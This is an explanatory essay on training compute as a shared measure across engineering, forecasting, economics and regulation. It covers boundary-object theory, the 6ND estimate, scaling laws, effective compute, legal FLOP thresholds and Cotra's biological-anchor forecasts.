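# Training compute as a boundary object among engineers, economists and regulators

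## What a boundary object is and what a FLOP count measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Engineers, forecasters, economists and lawmakers all use this count, and each group can interpret a figure such as 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion operations).

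An engineer would take the FLOP count as a guide to how well the model predicts, because a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. A forecaster would compare it with the compute that might be needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An economist would treat it as the quantity of one input, which a company buys as chips and electricity and combines with the work of researchers. A regulator in the European Union would treat it as a legal threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that models above the threshold pose systemic risk and attaches extra obligations to them.

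All four readings are correct, and none includes the others. Sociologists of science call something a boundary object when several groups use it together but each gives it a more exact meaning of its own. The concept helps with the open question of whether sharing a number for training compute has let these fields reason together or has kept them from noticing that they were measuring different things.

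### The museum at Berkeley

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) gave the concept of a boundary object its standard form. It examined the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, salaries and expeditions. She wanted a record of California's wildlife before settlement destroyed it. Joseph Grinnell, whom she chose as director, wanted to extend Darwin's theory by explaining how changing environments drive natural selection. For that he needed specimens from the same localities over decades, each with a note of the place, date and habitat of its capture.

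Amateur collectors wanted to take part in science and gain some standing for their conservation work. Backwoods trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that she could hardly persuade one to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull. The university's administrators wanted prestige and judged the museum largely by the funds it brought in.

These people never agreed on what the museum was for, and Star and Griesemer's main finding is that they did not need to. They all dealt with the same things, such as the species of birds and mammals, their habitats and the terrain of California. Grinnell added strict rules of method, including a standard format for field notebooks. The rules covered how to collect but not why, so a collector with no interest in evolutionary theory could follow them and a biologist could still use the results a generation later. People with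 no interest in preserving California's nature took part for money.

Star and Griesemer's evidence comes from one museum, seen mostly through the papers of its director and its patron. They acknowledge this managerial bias and attribute it partly to the archives, because the university kept its administrators' records in one place while the traces of amateur collectors were scattered. One well-documented case is enough to show that cooperation without consensus can happen, but not how often it does or how well the trappers thought it went.

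### The definition and the four types

Boundary objects, in the 1989 definition, are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and at the same time "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They have a loose structure in common use and a tight one inside the work of any single group. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum:

- Repositories are ordered collections, such as a library or the museum's own store of specimens. Each group takes what it needs and does not have to negotiate its purpose with the others.
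- An ideal type is a description that fits no particular case exactly and so can serve everywhere. Their example is the species, a concept that matches no single specimen.
- Coincident boundaries are objects with the same outline and different contents. The collectors' maps of California marked campsites and trails, while the biologists filled the same state borders with shaded "life zones".
- Standardized forms, such as the sheet that a collector completed on obtaining an animal, let scattered people send back the same kinds of information in the same order.

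Star and Griesemer did not consider their list of types complete, and they expected real objects to mix them. Training compute mixes at least three. A FLOP count resembles an entry on a standardized form that anyone can fill in for any model. A database of models and their counts is a repository. A legal threshold is a coincident boundary, because a lawyer and an engineer can refer to the same group of models above 10^25 FLOP while the lawyer associates it with duties and the engineer with expected performance.

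### Star's correction

The term spread far beyond museums. In *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (*This Is Not a Boundary Object*), Star (2010) set out three components of the concept and complained that later work had mostly used only one, interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups can read the same object differently. Nearly everything has this flexibility, including a flag or a sunset, so on its own it does little to distinguish boundary objects from other things.

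Another component is how work is arranged around the object. The groups have a shared task, and the object is shaped by what that task requires. The web essay *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects* summarizes Star's point as being that boundary objects arise when members of different communities must collaborate and so share an information requirement, though their interests differ. The remaining component is movement. People go back and forth between the loose version that all the groups use and the exact version that one group uses for its own work, and Star thought that readers had often confused this movement with flexibility of meaning.

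Her best illustration is an inaccurate map of the human brain. David Ferrier, a Victorian physiologist, had located functions in the brains of monkeys by applying electric current to the surface. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from his monkey map onto a drawing of a human brain. In the German translation of the essay in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), Star compares this to explaining Cleveland's traffic with a plan of the Paris metro. Ferrier's paper was still a great success. Clinicians and physiologists could use the map to talk to one another and exchange data, and anyone who needed an accurate map, such as for an operation, adapted the drawing.

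The same essay describes how doctors in nineteenth-century England gave the families of epileptic patients printed sheets for recording the symptoms and times of seizures. The families filled in the sheets and added in the margins what they thought was relevant, such as too much hot soup the day before, exposure to night air, or a carriage ride alone. The doctors filed the sheets and ignored the margins. Both stories bear on a number as coarse as a FLOP count. Ferrier's map is evidence that people can cooperate around an inexact object. The seizure sheets suggest that a standard form can also drop what some of its users know without anyone noticing.

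Star also wrote, in a passage that Samuel Moore quotes, that people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", try over time to control the movement between the loose and exact versions of a boundary object and to make the two equivalent. A legal threshold in FLOP is such an attempt. Engineers share FLOP counts as round powers of ten, and legislators have given one of those values legal force.

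For training compute, the three components translate into three questions.

1. Is the object really shared? People in several fields may write "10^25 FLOP" and count different operations by different rules. President Biden's executive order on AI of 2023, since revoked, set its line at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", in the wording that *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes, and that is already not quite a count of FLOP. If the rules differ enough, the fields have a word in common and little else.
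2. Does each group have its own exact use? A formula that takes compute and returns a predicted error would pass. A speech in which 10^25 just means "very big" would not.
3. Do results travel back and forth? A finding in one field should be able to change the work of another, and the reply should be able to come back. Where the traffic runs one way only, one group has simply borrowed another's number, or has had to accept it. Star and Griesemer list imposition and coercion among the alternatives to boundary objects, and such a case may belong there.

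### Proxy and target

A proxy is a quantity that people use in place of one that is harder to measure, called the target. When an insurer sets premiums by a driver's age, age is the proxy and the chance of a crash is the target.

Much of the difference between the four readings of 10^25 FLOP is in what the number is used to estimate. Engineers use it to estimate a model's performance, forecasters to estimate how near transformative AI is, and regulators to estimate risk. Economists may not use it to estimate anything else, because they can count compute directly as an input that firms pay for and use up.

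Regulators want to estimate risk, which is the target furthest from what a FLOP count measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, describes FLOP as a proxy for a model's potential capabilities and, elsewhere, compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Getting from compute to risk takes three steps: from compute to prediction error, from error to what the model can do, and from what it can do to the harm it may cause. The engineers' regularity covers only the first step. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) takes the second in a single sentence, inferring from the predictability of error that compute is a reasonable proxy for capabilities, and many policy papers go on from there to risk.

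*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three weaknesses of compute as a threshold metric. Models that handle different modalities, such as text or images, use vastly different amounts of compute, which makes them hard to compare by this metric. Algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of compute produces more capability than it did a few years earlier. A FLOP count also leaves out how companies distribute a model and how widely people adopt it, although much of the risk depends on both.

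Regulators would use so distant a proxy mostly because of timing. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, but people often discover what a model can do only after its training or even its release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that it would be better to tie rules directly to capabilities and risks. The *California Report* adds that fairly authoritative ways to measure compute exist and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check a developer's figure independently. The chips also come from a concentrated supply chain, which is why *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* compares compute with uranium enrichment as a means of control.

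The obvious alternative to training compute is statistics on how people use a model after release, which can track risk well but are hard to collect. Training compute is easy to measure but may track risk poorly. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes this trade-off and reports that researchers have not settled it. Some favour compute thresholds if lawmakers design them well, some would drop them as poor proxies, and others would keep them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. The main question is how much accuracy a regulator should give up for a number that is available in time.

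### Amounts, speeds and the two kinds of compute

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Writers easily confuse them because the plural "FLOPs" differs from "FLOPS", an older abbreviation for FLOP/s, only in the capitalisation of the last letter.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in a large training run. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reach 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Half as many chips would take about 58 days to reach the same count. Training compute is the product of the chips' combined speed and the time they run, so neither the size of the data centre nor the length of the run can be worked out from it alone. A rule written in FLOP applies to models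 rather than to machines, which a rule written in FLOP/s would cover.

Training compute also leaves out everything that happens once the model is in use. Inference compute is the number of operations spent on running a trained model, and it grows with every question that users put to it. The EU presumption, according to *Beyond Training*, is silent on inference, as are the other training-compute thresholds that the paper reviews. The omission matters because developers can trade one kind of compute against the other: a model that spends more operations on each answer can make up for some missing training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a simple repair, admittedly imperfect, which is to score a model by a weighted sum of logarithms:

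score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Here a and b are weights that someone would have to choose or fit. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in inference compute adds the same amount to the score, regardless of the model's starting point. Two models with the same training FLOP count can therefore have different scores, and a threshold on training compute alone would not distinguish them.

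### A scale of model sizes

Each step on the usual scale of training compute is a factor of ten. OpenAI and Google published enough about GPT-3 and PaLM, two large language models, to place them accurately on this scale. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, so the value below is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind notable models. The entry for Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also an Epoch AI estimate and is the roughest of the four.

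| Step on the scale | Model and date | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 FLOP | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 |
| above 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | several times 10^26 |

The FLOP count rose more than sixtyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in under three years, while the quality of the figures fell. Companies do not necessarily disclose the exact compute behind their models, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that they may not even keep track of it. Outsiders therefore often have to rely on estimates for the largest training runs, where the legal thresholds are set.

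## How engineers count compute and what they predict from it

Engineers usually work out a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text used to train it:

C ≈ 6ND

Engineers estimate training compute with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (or weights, the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the rule for transformers, the design behind almost all large language models, and the rule has been the standard estimate since.

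### Where the six comes from

A transformer consists mostly of large grids of weights. As a token passes through a grid, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so for a model with N weights, the forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes about 2N FLOP per token.

In the backward pass, the chip works out how to correct the prediction by calculating how a small change in each weight would have affected the error. It also calculates the effect of a small change in each input, because that result is used to correct the weights in the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so together they add 4N operations to the forward pass's 2N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. *CWM* (2025) derives the rule this way.

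Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Its pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The rule omits attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute attention needs depends on the length of the text as well as the shape of the model. *CWM* gives it as 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the length of the sequence, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. For Llama, with 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and sequences of about 8,000 tokens, attention adds roughly 4%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that about 5% of the training used sequences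 sixteen times as long. Its detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, 6 or 7% above the rule's count.

Other models show gaps of similar size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares a full count with 6ND for six models and reports ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. The paper also shows that a single run can have several totals. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind first published 5.76 × 10^23, and the paper's more detailed method gives 6.3 × 10^23.

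### The same run from chip-hours

An outsider who does not know N and D can start from the hardware instead:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mainly waiting for data or for one another.

Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's figures for the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours of training for the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format that Meta used, and Meta reports a utilisation of 38 to 43%. Multiplying these figures gives between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 25% more than the 6ND estimate.

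Attention explains part of the gap. Hardware failures probably explain little, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a failure every three hours lowered Llama's utilisation by only about 1%. A likelier cause is that the chip-hours cover more than pre-training. Meta lists total training time, which may include later tuning to follow instructions, whereas 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is for pre-training alone. A little extra time would close the gap, because an average utilisation of 37% over all the listed hours would reproduce the detailed count.

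Erben and colleagues found that the two methods of estimating training compute differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both were possible. That hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs tenfold, but it could determine whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold.

### What the rule leaves open

A FLOP count does not include the precision of the numbers used. According to NVIDIA, the peak speed of an H100 doubles, to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, when it uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A company that makes this switch can therefore do the same FLOP in about half the time, and an outsider who assumes the wrong format will misjudge the compute by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues note that, at equal FLOP, a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16.

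The count is harder to interpret when the weights have only one bit, because additions can then replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the rule could fall as low as 0.16 for such models, but they derive this figure from the energy saved, so it is no longer a count of operations.

Recomputation raises the number of operations without improving the model. Chips often lack the memory to keep every intermediate result of the forward pass until the backward pass uses it, so engineers discard some results and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token and turns the 6 into an 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) takes a formula for training time from Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, and that formula also contains an 8. Meta avoided this recomputation for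 Llama's 8,000-token sequences.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters. Using all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 18.

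Finally, 6ND covers only the run that produced the finished model. Developers also make trial runs, and some runs fail. Preparation can take substantial compute. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search for good training settings used about as much compute as a set of scaling experiments. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded runs because they regard those runs as contributions to general knowledge rather than to one model. An economist estimating the model's development cost would have good reason to include them, and lawmakers have had to write their own counting rules.

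### Scaling laws

Engineers use compute most directly to predict loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because the next token in a text is not always predictable.

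A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and compute (C). Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss is proportional to C^−0.05 when model size is optimal for the compute used, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11%. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. Over the next two years, developers built much larger models but trained most of them, including GPT-3 and Gopher, on about 300 billion tokens.

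Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that this advice was wrong. They estimated that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

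They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the model makes at each step. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all their models, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Small amounts of data therefore seemed less useful than they were. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points to another cause, which is that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns tokens into numbers and makes up a large share of the total in small models.

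Hoffmann and colleagues expressed loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grows. The other constants are fitted to the results of the training runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were inaccurate. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the runs from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula.

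| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The error barely affected the main recommendation, because DeepMind had also estimated the best split of compute between model size and data by two other methods. Both gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, and the corrected fit agrees with them.

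DeepMind reported the exponent that links model size to compute more precisely than its data supported. Its interval was 0.454 to 0.455, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have taken some 600,000 training runs to establish. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the exponent and put it at about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide.

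### Why the split between size and data matters

The formula depends on N and D separately, so C alone does not determine the loss. For a given C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The exponent is close to zero because α and β are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute changes the best ratio by only about 11%, which is why a fixed rule of 20 tokens per parameter can work.

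The corrected constants give a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The difference looks small, but most of the loss is the fixed 1.82, and a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher with about half of Gopher's compute. A more lopsided split does far worse. If DeepMind had spent Chinchilla's compute on a model with one billion parameters, the formula would give a loss of about 2.19, which a balanced run could reach with less than a hundredth of the compute. (The example lies far outside the data behind the fit, so the exact number means little.)

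The best split between model size and training data minimises loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now depart from it on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they train small models on far more data than the rule recommends because small models are cheap to run. Meta did so with the smaller Llama 3 models. For these models, FLOP overstates performance, because a balanced run with the same FLOP would perform better.

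Even the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the data and the training method. Meta ran its own experiments, with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP per run, and extrapolated to a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice DeepMind's ratio. Meta also found that the loss becomes less sensitive to small changes in the split between parameters and tokens as compute grows, so it could settle on 405 billion parameters with little concern about the difference.

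The formula is less dependable for forecasting the loss itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in DeepMind's data and compared its predictions with the losses of the larger runs. The formula described the full data set well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs widened. This is a serious limitation because the main reason to have a scaling law is to forecast runs that are too expensive to repeat.

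### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people care about what a model can do rather than its loss. Meta tried to link the two for Llama with a two-step forecast. Its engineers first related training FLOP to the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They then added results from the older Llama 2 models and fitted an S-shaped curve from that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. They extrapolated from 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and only slightly underestimated the final score.

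This is good evidence that compute can predict a benchmark score before training begins, but the conditions were favourable. Meta knew the data and methods behind both the small models and the large one, while an outsider who knows only a model's FLOP count has much less information. The benchmark was also easy for a model of this size. The 405B model scored 96.9%, and near the top of an S-shaped curve even a poor forecast of the probability causes only a small error in the score.

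The relationship is looser across models from different developers. Erben and colleagues show a clear trend towards lower loss with more compute among 231 language models. Summarising other research, they say that compute is only weakly linked to average scores over many tasks, though still useful for predicting them, and that its link to scores on individual tasks is unreliable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes in its review of the evidence that loss can keep improving while a score stays flat, and that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks.

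Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with almost equal compute, so nobody could have predicted from FLOP how their results would differ. Chinchilla did better on average across the 57 MMLU subjects and in 51 of them individually, but it did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

A little extra training can also change a single score a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. This should trouble a regulator worried about one dangerous skill more than the noise in the averages does, because that skill could improve sharply while the FLOP count hardly changed.

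### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given performance. To compare runs from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated base year. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, with 2024 as the base year.

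The multiplier is hard to estimate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Over three years, this compounds to a factor of 8 to 216. A run of 10^25 FLOP could therefore count as anywhere from 8 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the standards of three years earlier.

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), they fitted a scaling law with an added time trend to language models going back to 2012. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of prediction had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year. In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues combined benchmark scores into a single scale, used it to measure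 progress, and got a somewhat higher rate. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that the figure might be as high as 60 times a year.

These estimates partly measure different things. Ho's 2024 estimate is based on how well models predict text, while the later ones are based on benchmark performance. Scher's estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after some model has first reached it. Developers who are catching up can train on the answers of stronger models, which may quickly improve their models' scores without reducing the compute needed for a new frontier model as much.

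Earlier estimates implied that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and, even after allowing for others described in the literature, could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest seemed to come from the move from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. In their experiments the transformer's advantage grew with compute, so it was modest in small models and very large at the frontier.

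If that is right, one multiplier cannot convert old FLOP into new FLOP at every scale. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−p with an old method and as C^−q with a new one. The old method then needs m times as much compute to match the new one, where

m = k × C^(q/p − 1)

and k is a constant. When p and q are equal, m is the same at every scale and effective compute works as intended. If q is 20% larger than p, m grows by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

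DeepMind's change to the split between model size and data had a similar effect. Training on 300 billion tokens was about right for a model with 15 billion parameters, so the new rule would have saved no compute at that size. By the corrected formula, it would have halved the compute needed to match Gopher. For Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, it would have saved about two thirds. The same change would therefore have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1, 2 or 3, depending on the size of the model.

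Some training improvements help large models less than small ones. Meta found that ending the training of its 8B model with problems from the GSM8K training set raised its score on similar problems by 24%, while the effect on the 405B model was negligible. Anyone who converts a FLOP count into effective compute therefore has to state the scale and the measure of performance as well as the base year.

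Engineers use training compute to predict a model's loss on text like its training data, given a known training method and a near-optimal split of compute between model size and amount of data. With further measurements from related models, they can also predict performance on some benchmarks, but they cannot determine what a particular model can do from its FLOP count alone.

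## Compute in biological-anchor forecasts as a requirement to be met

A forecaster predicting when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive works in the opposite direction from an engineer, starting with the result and estimating how much compute would be enough to produce it. Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so there were no earlier versions to extrapolate from. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) instead used the human brain and its evolution as reference points. She wrote the draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI.

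Cotra's model compares, for each year, the compute needed to train a transformative model with the compute the richest developer could and would buy. The chance that someone can train such a model by 2040, for example, is the chance that the amount needed is below the amount affordable in 2040. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes compute as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra counts a model as transformative only if it would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

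### From a brain to a training run

The calculation begins with the brain's computing speed. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, reviewed the neuroscience in 2020. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals a second, but it is harder to estimate how many FLOP each signal corresponds to. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Cotra used the same figure as her median.

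She then multiplied it by ten. Machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that they typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. But a useful model could do without many of the skills that brains evolved for. Cotra settled on 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the amount of experience a person has in a second.

That is a cost of running the model. To get from there to a cost of training it, she needed the model's size. Neural networks of the time did about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran, and Cotra assumed 0.1 to 10 runs per second, in line with human reaction and reading speeds. Her median was 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had. She put these figures into a formula for training compute:

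training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. Training takes K × P^α of these pieces, with K and α fitted to earlier models.

Cotra's median for α was 0.8, which fell between conflicting estimates. In the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues, data grew much more slowly than model size, implying an α as low as 0.37. Theory suggested 1, and DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments gave about the same value two years later. With Cotra's medians, training takes roughly 10^13 pieces of feedback, or 10^29 FLOP for every second of horizon. Her full calculation, which combines whole probability distributions, gives about ten times more.

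The engineers' rule provides a check that Cotra did not have. At 20 tokens per parameter, 6ND gives 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP to train a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to Cotra's median of about 10^31 for a model that learns from short horizons. The agreement is partly luck, because she assumed far fewer examples than the Chinchilla rule gives and far more compute per example.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that runs a research project might not get any for months. Cotra thought that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Evolution selected for quick learning over whole generations, and it might similarly take months or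 years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do with homework, and a model can build long chains of reasoning from short steps. Some skills learned over minutes may carry over to longer tasks. In one simple calculation, a share q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody had measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the compute by a factor of about 150,000.

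### Six anchors

Cotra split the horizons into three ranges and added three estimates that use biology differently. She weighted each of the six by her probability that it describes the sufficient training run that uses the least compute.

| Anchor | What it uses | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's compute from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
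| Genome | The brain's speed, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
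| None of these | More than evolution used | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, because the models of 2020 already needed far more experience than a person gets. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, had played the video game StarCraft for the equivalent of 400,000 years.

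For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a tiny worm, running at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among compact genomes instead of whole brains. A genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra assumed a model with that many parameters and a horizon of years. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but thought the number might indicate how much of a larger model's training needs long horizons.

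Cotra also used economic evidence in her estimate. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, she reasoned, some company would already have trained one and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

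Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and put the probability that it or something needing less compute would work at 80%. She was open about how much the weights depended on intuition. The medians differ by a factor of 10^13, so shifting weight from one end of the table to the other changes the forecast greatly.

### What the requirement stands for

All of these figures are for "2020 architectures and algorithms". They estimate how much compute researchers would need if they could use as much as they wanted and had a few years to design a training run with the methods of 2020. Cotra lowered the requirement for later years to account for better methods. This is the same adjustment as effective compute, with 2020 as the base year.

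The convention needs a link between the unchanging brain and the methods of a particular year, which the tenfold markup on the brain's speed is supposed to supply. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who pointed out that Cotra drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given a similar markup 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence about algorithms in 2020. Cotra also compared AI models with animals of similar computing power, judging AlphaStar about as sophisticated as a bee. That comparison does depend on the date, but it is also the most subjective one.

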